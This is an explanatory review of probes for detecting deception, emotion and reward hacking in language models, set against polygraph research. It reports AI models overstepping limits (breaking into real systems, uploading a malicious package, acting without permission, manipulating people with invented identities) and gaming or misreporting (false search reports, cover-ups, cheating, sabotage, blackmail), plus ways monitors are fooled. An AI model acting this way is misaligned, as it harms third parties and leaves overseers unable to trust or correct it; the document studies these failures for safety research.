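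In another case, Mythos 5 was asked to search a knowledge base exhaustively but made one search, reported that no relevant papers existed, and stopped. A probe for a different concept, "instruction violation", flagged the session. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model thought it was running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left.

Anthropic also estimated that Mythos 5's text had a negative tone in about 1.4% of its Claude Code sessions. The most common cause, in 34.7% of those sessions, was that the model had acted without the user's permission, and another 11.6% involved confident errors and false claims. So negative emotion sometimes accompanies misbehaviour. But these figures come from text, not probes, and the model may well have expressed regret only after the user complained, which would be too late for a warning.

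*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the models Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz found few surprises in the card's model welfare assessment, the section that contained many of the emotion readings in earlier system cards.

### Attacks on real systems

More serious incidents became known in the summer of 2026. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

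Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It did not try to hide its actions, and Anthropic found no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading. This looks more like self-deception than lying to someone else.

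This is also the kind of case where a reading from inside the model would be most valuable. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident because they too accepted the reasoning. Anthropic's internal evidence came mainly from the natural language autoencoder and a tool that compares activations with those that usually precede particular words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions treated the environment as real. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts.

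An emotion probe might struggle to flag a false story that the model has come to believe. Polygraphs have the same problem, because a person who believes a false story has little reason to fear being caught in a lie.

The researchers also paused the recorded sessions and questioned the models, the closest anyone has come to a polygraph examination in these cases. They asked an internal research model that had broken into several outside systems whether it would continue if it knew for certain its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on with its task. The autoencoder's descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these answers, and no reliable sign in the answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

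That comparison is better than anything available for emotion probes, because it sets suspicious answers beside more honest answers to the same question. But the sign appeared in only 10 of the 210 answers, or under 5%. Even if only half of the 210 were rationalisations, a monitor using this sign would have missed about 90% of them.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found behaviour that looks more like deceit during a test in which it deliberately allowed Mythos 5 to access the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the 19 attempted hacking actions included trying to get harmful code into an open-source project and using invented online identities to manipulate people.

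When Axios published its report, AISI wasn't yet sure when the agent had understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. If it thought everything was fictional, the invented identities were closer to role-play than to lying. Even so, transcripts like these would test a deception monitor better than a failed proof would, because they contain an attempt to mislead people.

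### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main episodes from the two system cards. Deceit here means trying to give a person or a safeguard a false impression. Distress readings include the guilt feature, although it isn't an emotion vector, but exclude boredom.

| | Deceit present | Deceit absent or not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Distress reading high** | None | Unprovable inequality; broken tool; answer thrashing; emptied files; furious writer; long optimisation session |
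| **Distress reading low or unreported** | Permissions cover-up; leaked-answer cover-up; missing image; disguised web address; unmentioned reference solution | Blocked permissions flag; nearly all ordinary work |

The six episodes with high distress and no clear deceit show that distress does not always mean deception. Deception could still be more likely when distress is high, but testing that would require knowing how common each combination of distress and deceit is.

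No recorded episode combines high distress with clear deceit, though some may exist. The "desperate" reading rose before Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed blackmail, but blackmail is a threat, not a lie. Anthropic also mentions that distress readings sometimes rose before Mythos Preview cheated on tasks, but doesn't say whether the model was open about the shortcut. If it then claimed to have solved the task properly, those sessions would count as cases of high distress with clear deceit.

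The five deceitful episodes are even harder to interpret because Anthropic hasn't published a distress reading for any of them, so we can't tell whether distress was low.

The split in the table between distressed models and deceitful ones may reflect what researchers were looking for in each assessment. Anthropic described the inequality, the broken tool and answer thrashing in its assessment of the model's welfare, where researchers were looking for distress. It described the cover-ups in its assessment of the model's alignment, where they were looking for signs that the model knew it was breaking rules.

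The remaining cell, with neither a known distress reading nor deceit, contains almost everything Claude does. Case reports leave out these uneventful sessions, which would make up nearly all of a monitor's input.

### How the cases were chosen

Researchers found some of these episodes because the behaviour was bad and others, including the sessions flagged for guilt, boredom, anxiety and resignation, because a reading was high. A search that starts from high readings can't find deceit that the probe missed, so it can't measure the probe's sensitivity. Polygraph studies have a similar problem when they take their cases from confessions that followed a failed test.

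Choosing the emotion afterwards makes a probe look better than it is. Take 171 emotion readings, the number available for Sonnet 4.5, and call a reading high if it is in the top 1% for that emotion. If the readings were independent, the chance of at least one high reading in a perfectly harmless session would be

1 − 0.99^171 ≈ 82%

Emotion readings overlap a great deal, so the true figure is lower. It would be 18% with only 20 independent readings. Either way, a researcher who checks every emotion after an incident has a good chance of finding one that seems to fit.

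The episodes also lack matched honest cases, such as sessions with the same impossible inequality problem in which the model admitted failure. The broken tool session comes closest, since the "desperate" reading rose there too and the model apologised honestly, but the task was different. Anthropic used similar transcripts for comparison in its study of destructive actions, so the method is feasible.

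Peiris proposed reading the emotion vectors in the two Mythos Preview cover-ups. Two flat readings would still be compatible with a fairly good probe, because a probe that catches 77% of cover-ups would miss both about 5% of the time (0.23² ≈ 0.05). A probe that catches only 23% would flag both equally often, so two positive readings would also be compatible with a poor probe.

Finally, nearly all the published readings come from one developer, which also chose which sessions to describe. Outside researchers can't easily check the readings because they don't have the models' activations. Anthropic has released the full transcript of the PyPI incident, which anyone could run through an open model. That model's emotion vectors would show how it represents the incident, but not what was happening inside Mythos 5 when it uploaded the package.

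## Tests of probes trained to detect lying directly

An emotion probe can detect a lie only if the model's emotion readings change when it lies. A deception probe doesn't depend on that link, because it is trained on labelled examples of honesty and dishonesty. There is no particular reason it would flag an honest answer given while the model's fear reading is high. But it will learn any difference that separates the honest examples from the dishonest ones, and they rarely differ only in honesty.

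### The first strong results

The best-known early probe of this kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team told the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then supplied the same answer in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the…". They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe had to learn how the instruction to deceive changed the activations, not whether the statement was true.

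The probe was trained on plain facts, but it reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which, for example, a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The researchers reported that, with the threshold set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers.

That second figure is sensitive to how the threshold is set. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AISI, repeated the work and found that the released code didn't set the threshold as the original paper described. The code used individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary answers, instead of first averaging the scores within each answer. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of deceptive answers caught on one role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%, but didn't affect the AUROC.

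A 1% false positive rate on ordinary requests is also weak evidence of how often a probe would flag honest answers in situations that involve deception. Later researchers found that probes of this type often flagged fiction and harmless role-play, even though a model that writes a con artist's dialogue for a novelist isn't deceiving the novelist. The probes seemed to be reacting partly to deception as a topic, or to the difference between creative writing and factual answers.

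### What the model believes

To test a deception probe, researchers need cases where they know the model lied. They can usually check whether a statement is false, but it is a lie only if the model also believes it is false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe the claim, or may have learned to produce those words as a reflex.

The easiest way to test a probe is to instruct a model to lie about something it demonstrably knows, although this has the same weakness as a mock crime. In some of these tests, it is also unclear what the model believes, because a model told to play a character might adopt the character's beliefs while playing it.

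The alternative is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal it denies. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The creators of one group, which had learned to underperform on tests, had themselves written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

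Many of these organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which is also unreliable at describing itself. Without any hidden-goal training, it wrongly answered yes to 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives and similar matters. On a different set of questions, it claimed to have habits it didn't have, such as inventing citations, 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. If a model is wrong about whether it has a hidden goal, a probe that accurately reads its beliefs will give investigators the wrong answer.

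Labels can also be wrong because the answer key is wrong. One dataset labels a model as lying if it answers a dangerous science question correctly when the phrasing is harmless but incorrectly when the question sounds harmful. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but a detector tested on wrong labels could look worse than it is.

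Researchers cannot fully avoid this problem. To prove that a model organism is lying, its creators must find evidence of what it really believes, and finding that evidence is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can detect. Polygraph studies that rely on confessions have a similar problem.

### The AISI study

Cooney and colleagues tried to supply better test cases. For prompted lies, they used trivia questions that a model answered correctly when nobody asked it to lie. They then gave the model one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lies, with motives ranging from pressure to role-play. This produced about 5,000 samples in total. They tested 31 models this way, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

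They also trained 13 model organisms, based on two Qwen models, that reason about their hidden behaviour in private and deny it in their visible answers. One treats its user as female. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine form "allée". If the user asks directly about their own gender, it reasons in private that it has this information, then replies that it doesn't.

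The researchers kept only conversations in which the model's private reasoning clearly showed the belief. For some organisms, they also checked that the belief affected behaviour in new situations. The two versions of the gender organism used the trained gender in 60% and 78% of new cases where it was relevant. An organism that underperforms in maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is better evidence of belief than there was for most earlier organisms, although a belief wouldn't necessarily show up in every response.

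The study compared four detectors. The first is the Goldowsky-Dill probe. The second is a new probe called Did-You-Lie, which reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether its last message was a lie. The third looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions asked after a statement. The fourth is another language model, which reads the whole conversation, including the private reasoning, and judges whether the first model lied.

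The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
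| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The model that read the private reasoning did much better on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had chosen those conversations because the reasoning revealed the belief, which made detection easier.

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. On the organisms, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored the lie above the honest answer in about three out of four pairs, yet its balanced accuracy was close to chance. That can happen when nearly all the scores fall below a threshold chosen on ordinary conversations. A probe that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52, however well it ranks the answers below the threshold. A threshold chosen for the organisms might have recovered some of the accuracy, but an operator looking for an unknown lie has no labelled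 examples for choosing one.

The probes also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret through written instructions instead of training. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still did no better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its failure on the organisms was probably due to their training.

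All four detectors generally caught prompted lies more easily in more capable models. It's unclear whether that would hold for lies that come from training, since the model organisms were all about the same size. Cooney and colleagues think detectors could still be useful as one of several tools for auditing a model, where a moderate signal is worth having. But they say current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

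### A much larger training set

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on some of the same organisms. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, trained their probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including deception games, pressure to lie, and assistants misreporting a tool's output.

They targeted "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false, whether or not it intended to mislead anyone. They accepted any of three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation clearly states the fact, the model states it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model's training required it to learn the fact. Nearly all of their training examples rely on the first kind, because a conversation that contradicts itself can be labelled without investigating the model.

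About three-quarters of the examples end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends only on the final reply. An example counts as honest if the assistant lies and then admits it, and as dishonest if the assistant tells the truth and then claims to have lied. A probe therefore can't do well just by detecting deception somewhere in the conversation, or by learning that "yes" is usually honest.

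At test time, the researchers often add a question of this kind themselves and compare the probe's score f for the two possible replies. After "Did you respond truthfully?", the calculation is

contrast = f(conversation + "Yes") − f(conversation + "No")

The false reply should score higher, which is "Yes" if the model lied earlier and "No" if it was honest. If a conversation about an overdose raises both scores by 0.2, the difference between them stays the same, so the alarming subject alone doesn't cause a false alarm. The two replies differ by only one word, so they match much more closely than the questions a polygraph examiner compares.

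### Catching sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces in which an AI agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a second task. They used 14 scenarios and 700 runs. The probe had to distinguish steps the agent took after starting the secret task from its earlier steps and from all steps in honest runs.

The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. In BashArena, a second and larger test, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The gap was much wider at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of honest steps, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's sabotage steps than a text monitor did. Probes also need far less compute, because they reuse activations the model has already produced.

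These are the best results for any deception probe discussed here, but the test favoured the probes in some ways. The agents sabotaged the work because the researchers had instructed them to. The probes read activations from a model that had received those instructions, whereas the text monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt or private reasoning. The steps before the sabotage began are a useful control for this, because the agent already had its instructions but the probe was not supposed to flag anything.

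The researchers also set each threshold using the honest steps of the test itself, which an operator couldn't do in advance. For BashArena, they asked the agent specifically whether it had taken "actions towards a hidden side task". Vaguer questions had caused false alarms in long runs, so an operator would have to know roughly what to ask.

### The same organisms, a different result

Hollinsworth and colleagues then ran their probes on seven kinds of organism from the AISI study and an eighth of their own. They asked each organism about the hidden goal it had and about goals it didn't have, much as a concealed information test mixes the true detail with false ones. Each organism denied having any of the goals, so only one of its denials was a lie. For five of the eight organisms, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. It was 81% and 83% for the two gender organisms, and 63% for the one that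 underperforms in maths.

Several changes could explain the improvement. The AISI probes were trained on narrow material, such as which country a city is in, and each read a single layer of the model. The FAR.AI probes were trained on far more varied examples and read six layers and many tokens at once. Comparing the two possible replies may also have helped.

Some of the apparent improvement comes from the choice of measure. AISI's most discouraging numbers are balanced accuracies at a threshold fixed on ordinary chat, whereas FAR.AI's main numbers are AUROCs. Comparing AUROCs is fairer and still shows a large gain, from a median of 0.75 for the AISI probes to 0.91 for FAR.AI's most complex probe. However, the two sets of test questions weren't identical, and FAR.AI kept only the lies that a monitor reading the private reasoning flagged and the honest denials that it didn't flag.

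A simpler method that uses no probe did equally well on the organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had been truthful and measured how likely it was to answer "no" instead of "yes". The median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. These models deny their goals, but "no" is still more likely relative to "yes" when the denial is false. The results on the organisms therefore don't give a strong reason to prefer probes to careful questioning, but on sabotage the probes clearly outperformed this method at a strict threshold.

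The two teams also disagree about whether the maths organism is lying. Cooney and colleagues considered it well established that the organism believes it underperforms, because it reasoned about doing so on nearly every new maths question. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not believe this when someone only asks about the behaviour. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, their AUROC rose from 63% to 93%, and results from a separate tool that describes activations in words also supported their account.

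Both teams could be right, since a model might have a habit that it can't report until it sees itself act on it. But this kind of explanation is risky, because if researchers can conclude from a probe's failure that the model had no belief to detect, no test can show that the probe is wrong. They need independent evidence of whether the model had a belief, which Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to provide.

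The researchers' own model organism shows how much a belief can depend on context. It secretly steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but behaves normally with users on the free tier. When it denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies while flagging 2% of honest denials. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged 2%. In one sense it was honest with the free users, because it had no such goal in those conversations. An auditor who tested only the free version would therefore have missed the goal even with a perfect lie detector.

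Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on lies that nobody had deliberately trained the models to tell. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive events. On 90 questions about such events, every probe had an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. The researchers used only answers that another language model had rated as extremely deceptive or entirely truthful. Ordinary evasions, which mix truth and falsehood, would presumably be harder to detect.

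Most of the FIBS training conversations are artificial, and few include private reasoning. In November, FAR.AI followed up with *SynthDeception* (2026), a set of more realistic scenarios in which AI agents work in several fields. The follow-up tests how the existing probes perform on these scenarios as models get larger, and whether probes trained on the scenarios can detect deception and sabotage elsewhere.

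Another study also suggests that the range of a detector's training examples matters. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector to decide which of a model's answers should go to expensive, trusted reviewers during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. But the method was brittle when the detector's training data didn't cover the kind of material the model was being trained on.

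### Flat-earthers and square brackets

A probe that separates honest from dishonest answers may have learned something that only correlates with honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The study ran eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the ordinary assistant.

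Most of the probes initially had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed instructions to play a character, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same instructions. For example, the answer that the Earth is round now followed instructions to play a flat-earther. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe and from 0.90 to 0.33 for AISI's Did-You-Lie probe, making both worse than guessing.

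Whether these are failures depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say. But if a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is round, the statement is true and the character thinks it is false, so a probe that tracks the character's beliefs might reasonably flag it. The developer has to decide which of two mistakes is worse. A monitor that flags every line spoken by a fictional flat-earther would raise false alarms for novelists, but one that always judges statements by the character's beliefs could miss a model that has slipped into a harmful role.

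Another of their tests is less open to dispute. The model has to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. It then gives either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but correctly formatted. The Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.14, so it rated the wrong answer as more honest in about 86% of comparisons. Seven other versions of earlier probes also scored below 0.5. The only probe that scored above 0.5 had scored well below it on the ordinary role-play test.

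This result suggests that many deception probes partly detect disobedience. Developers train models to be honest, so a dishonest answer usually breaks a rule, which makes dishonesty and disobedience hard to tell apart in ordinary training examples. A safety monitor using such a probe could flag a model that disobeys a user's instruction to give false information and miss one that lies on instruction.

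Von Klinski and colleagues found two further confusions in some probes. One was between honesty and an answer's likelihood, because models usually assign true answers a higher probability. The other was between the truth and what a character privately believes. They built a new probe that avoids all three confusions, partly by adding examples where the model is told to give wrong answers, so the truthful answer is both disobedient and unlikely. It scored 1.0 on all three tests and 0.98 with the characters, whether or not both answers followed the same instructions.

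The probe was designed to pass these tests, so its perfect scores aren't surprising. Its success with the characters is more impressive because its training examples contained no such role-play. But there are probably other confusions that nobody has tested for. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.17 when both answers came after the character's instructions.

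A small experiment suggests that a probe's readings can track what a model says without measuring what causes the model to say it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, had models from four families play a European scholar living in 1500. The models accepted 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and a truth probe's readings shifted to match. Removing the direction that the probe read reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. Such a probe could still be useful, but if its readings only correlate with lying in one setting, the correlation may not hold in others.

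### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe will suit every kind of deception. They kept the Goldowsky-Dill design but varied the pair of instructions used to train each probe. One pair covered lying under pressure, another covered concealment, and others dealt with exaggeration or bluffing. They tested the probes on ten deception datasets, using the small model Gemma 2 9B.

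The probe based on the original instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. Results varied much more between individual datasets. The original probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.374 on a test where pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew. A probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697 on that test.

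The 0.797 is an optimistic estimate because the researchers chose each top-scoring probe after seeing how all the probes did on the test data. With dozens of probes, some will score highest partly by luck. But in a separate experiment with made-up examples, probes matched to a known type of deception often did better than the original probe, so the benefit probably isn't all luck.

The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in accuracy among 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer explained under 3%. Results from only one pair of instructions may therefore reflect those instructions more than how well probes can work in general. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on examples from each test dataset, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect those lies, but a probe trained on one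 kind of lie often failed to detect another.

Hollinsworth and colleagues responded to the same problem by training one complex probe on many kinds of falsehood. Their results suggest that this can work better than Natarajan and colleagues expected, at least with large models. Designers still have to decide what the probe should detect. FIBS covers false statements, so it isn't meant to catch a model that misleads people using only true ones.

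### Probes for reward hacking

A model can also cheat without making any statement, so some researchers train probes to detect reward hacking instead. The AI company Goodfire compared simple, artificial code examples to find a direction in the model's activations associated with cheating. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), probes for this direction caught cheating that monitors reading the model's reasoning had missed, and they worked on material quite unlike their training examples.

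To see what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another described a program that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps. These passages are good evidence that the direction represents cheating rather than an incidental feature of the code examples. They also show that it responds to discussion of cheating even when nobody is cheating. The probe might therefore give a high score to a model that helpfully warns its user about a loophole in a test.

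Goodfire tested three leading open models on three common benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its broad definition of reward hacking included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. When cheating is this common, even a monitor that flags every run will be right at least half the time, so the share of honest runs that a probe flags is a much more informative measure than the share of its flags that are correct.

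Sometimes a probe isn't needed. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment in which a tiny model learned to exploit a bug planted in the program that checked its arithmetic. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the model's output. The model only learned crude tricks, though, and a probe would add more where cheating is hard to see.

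The situation can also change what a reading means. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* describes agents in a simulated household and a simulated online shop, and concludes that activations alone aren't enough to prevent reward hacking. The monitor should also account for the choices available to the agent. A high score probably matters more when the agent has a loophole it can exploit.

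### Comparison with emotion probes

Deception probes have a clear advantage over emotion probes because they are trained to detect deception itself, and their results are more convincing. But both kinds of probe also respond to things that often accompany what they are meant to detect.

| | Emotion probe | Deception probe | Reward-hacking probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An emotion concept, such as "desperate" | A statement the model believes is false, or an intention to deceive | Passing a test by a shortcut |
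| Source of labels | The emotion each story was meant to convey | Instructions to lie, or facts that the answer contradicts | Artificial code examples |
| Likely causes of false alarms | Another person's emotions, hard tasks, emotional vocabulary | Fiction, role-play, disobedience, unlikely answers | Discussions of cheating |

The labels used to train an emotion probe are easier to trust than those for a deception probe, since a story about a desperate tenant plainly involves desperation regardless of what the model represents as true. The difficulty arises when an operator uses the score to judge honesty. Most of the difficulty with a deception probe is in the labels, but researchers can at least investigate a bad label, as Cooney and colleagues did, and add training examples to remove a known confusion, as von Klinski and colleagues did. It's not obvious how to stop an emotion probe from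 responding to desperation when the model is being honest, because the probe is trained to detect desperation.

It would be useful to test emotion probes and lie-detection probes on the same labelled lies, but the AISI study, the role-play tests and the main FIBS experiments didn't include an emotion probe. Fomin, David and LeVi tested emotion vectors on harmful acts, not lies. The AUROCs of 0.77 for task badness and 0.987 for sabotage aren't comparable either, because the first came from cheating on impossible coding tasks and the second from agents with secret orders.

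The experiment should be fairly easy, because Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues have already built a "desperate" vector for Qwen3.6-27B, the model FAR.AI used for all eight organisms. Researchers could measure the vector's activation while each organism denies its actual goal and other goals it doesn't have. The true and false denials are nearly identical in wording and tone, so an emotion probe would probably do little better than guessing unless something like fear or guilt accompanies the false ones. Adding honest sessions full of failure and time pressure would show how often each probe wrongly flags a desperate but truthful model as lying.

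## Countermeasures and the effects of training

A countermeasure is anything a subject does to change a test's reading without changing the fact being tested. Polygraph researchers have studied countermeasures by coaching volunteers to beat the test. Language models pose a further problem because developers keep training them, which can change a probe's readings even when nobody intends it to.

### Coached liars

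Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) recruited 120 people from the general community for the best-known experiment, reported in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*. Twenty were innocent of a mock crime and 100 were guilty. A research assistant coached 80 of the guilty participants in a physical or a mental countermeasure. An examiner then gave everyone a comparison question test, using the techniques of real examinations.

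About half of the coached participants beat the test. The physical and mental countermeasures worked about equally well, and both were hard to detect by observation or with instruments. With 80 people, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The result comes from Honts, one of the test's main defenders.

Coaching seems to matter a good deal to whether countermeasures work. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, looked at 65 participants from four mock-crime experiments. Sixty percent of the guilty participants said they had tried to beat the test without training, mostly by relaxing or controlling their breathing. These attempts appear to have done little good.

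The concealed information test is also vulnerable to countermeasures. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, which uses an older name for the test, describes a mock-crime experiment with 40 participants who could earn money by appearing truthful. A physical countermeasure reduced the test's accuracy, and a mental one reduced it less.

Measuring brain activity instead of sweat did not make the concealed information test more robust to countermeasures. In *Lying in the Scanner* (2011), Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a brain-imaging version of the test identified 100% of individual liars when they used no countermeasures, but only 33% when they used one.

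The National Research Council considered countermeasures a potentially serious threat, because people can deliberately alter every bodily signal that a polygraph records. It didn't know whether examiners trained to look for countermeasures could spot them. It worried most about foreign agents, who have a strong motive to beat the test and employers who can train them to do it.

Countermeasures mainly weaken a passed test as evidence of innocence. The Council's illustrative test catches 80% of liars and wrongly fails 16% of truthful people. If a suspect has a 10% chance of being guilty, a pass normally lowers that chance to about 2.6%. If countermeasures let half of the guilty pass, and truthful people fail as often as before, a pass lowers it only to about 6.2%. A failed test loses less of its value as evidence, since it would still raise the chance of guilt to 26%, compared with 36% without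 countermeasures.

A language model, too, can come to score low on a probe while its conduct stays the same.

### A probe that reads backwards

Ordinary training can have a similar effect without any attempt at evasion. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues that tested deception probes on four models trained this way. Outside the models' training domain, the probes' average AUROC fell to 0.376, below the chance level of 0.5, although the training had never rewarded a low probe score. The standard deviation was 0.261, so some results were probably well above 0.5 and others far below it.

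Jayabahu showed that a gap in a probe's training examples can make the probe do worse than guessing. Such a result is therefore not enough by itself to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it.

The demonstration uses a simple game in which the model's instructions contain a secret number, 0 or 1, and someone claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The rewards favour telling allies the true number and rivals the other one. The demonstration then tests whether a truth probe can recover the secret number from the model's activations.

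In conversations with allies, the true number is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained only on these conversations could therefore have learned to read either one. In conversations with rivals the two are always opposites, so for any such probe

AUROC for the truth = 1 − AUROC for the prescribed answer

Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model until it lied to rivals every time. On those lies, a probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. The probe detected the answer the model had been trained to give, so it ranked true and false answers almost exactly backwards. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

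So the information was still present, at least in this game. The second probe had the advantage of being trained on labelled lies and on about twice as many examples. The secret number also appeared in the model's instructions, so the probe may have read a leftover copy of that text rather than anything like a belief. In a harder version, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. A probe could still recover it perfectly from the deeper layers, but that model was lying because it was instructed to. Three attempts to produce the same selective lying through rewards failed.

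Jayabahu did not examine the models behind the 0.376 figure and doesn't claim to have explained it. The experiment shows only that a score below 0.5 is poor evidence that a model has lost or hidden the truth. A researcher with labelled lies can discover that a probe's scores are inverted and still use it, but an operator watching for an unknown kind of lie won't have those labels.

Emotion probes could fail similarly. After each round of training, a developer might confirm that the "desperate" reading still rises on stories about desperate people and on impossible tasks. That would show the probe still tracks desperation, but not that desperation still comes before cheating.

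### Training a model to be calm

Training can also change how much distress a model expresses. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles and questions, then repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Over 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma-3-27B reached a rating of 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

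The difference seems to come from post-training, which turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the researchers had the models continue an answer that began neutrally, Gemma expressed high frustration in 2% of continuations before post-training and 6% afterwards, while the post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo never did.

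Those ratings measure the text, not the activations. Anthropic compared emotion vector readings in Claude Mythos Preview before and after post-training, using the same opening text, and found that most were similar. The readings that rose were for personality traits connected with rigour.

The model's behaviour changed more than its emotion readings did. Anthropic had the earlier and finished versions of the model continue transcripts cut just before the finished model misbehaved. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its authority more often than the earlier one, but deceived and took destructive actions somewhat less often. The comparisons of behaviour and emotion readings used different transcripts, and Anthropic cautions that normal behaviour is hard to define for a model that has not yet learned to be an assistant. Still, if cheating can become more common while emotion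 readings stay mostly the same, a monitor based on those readings could miss the change.

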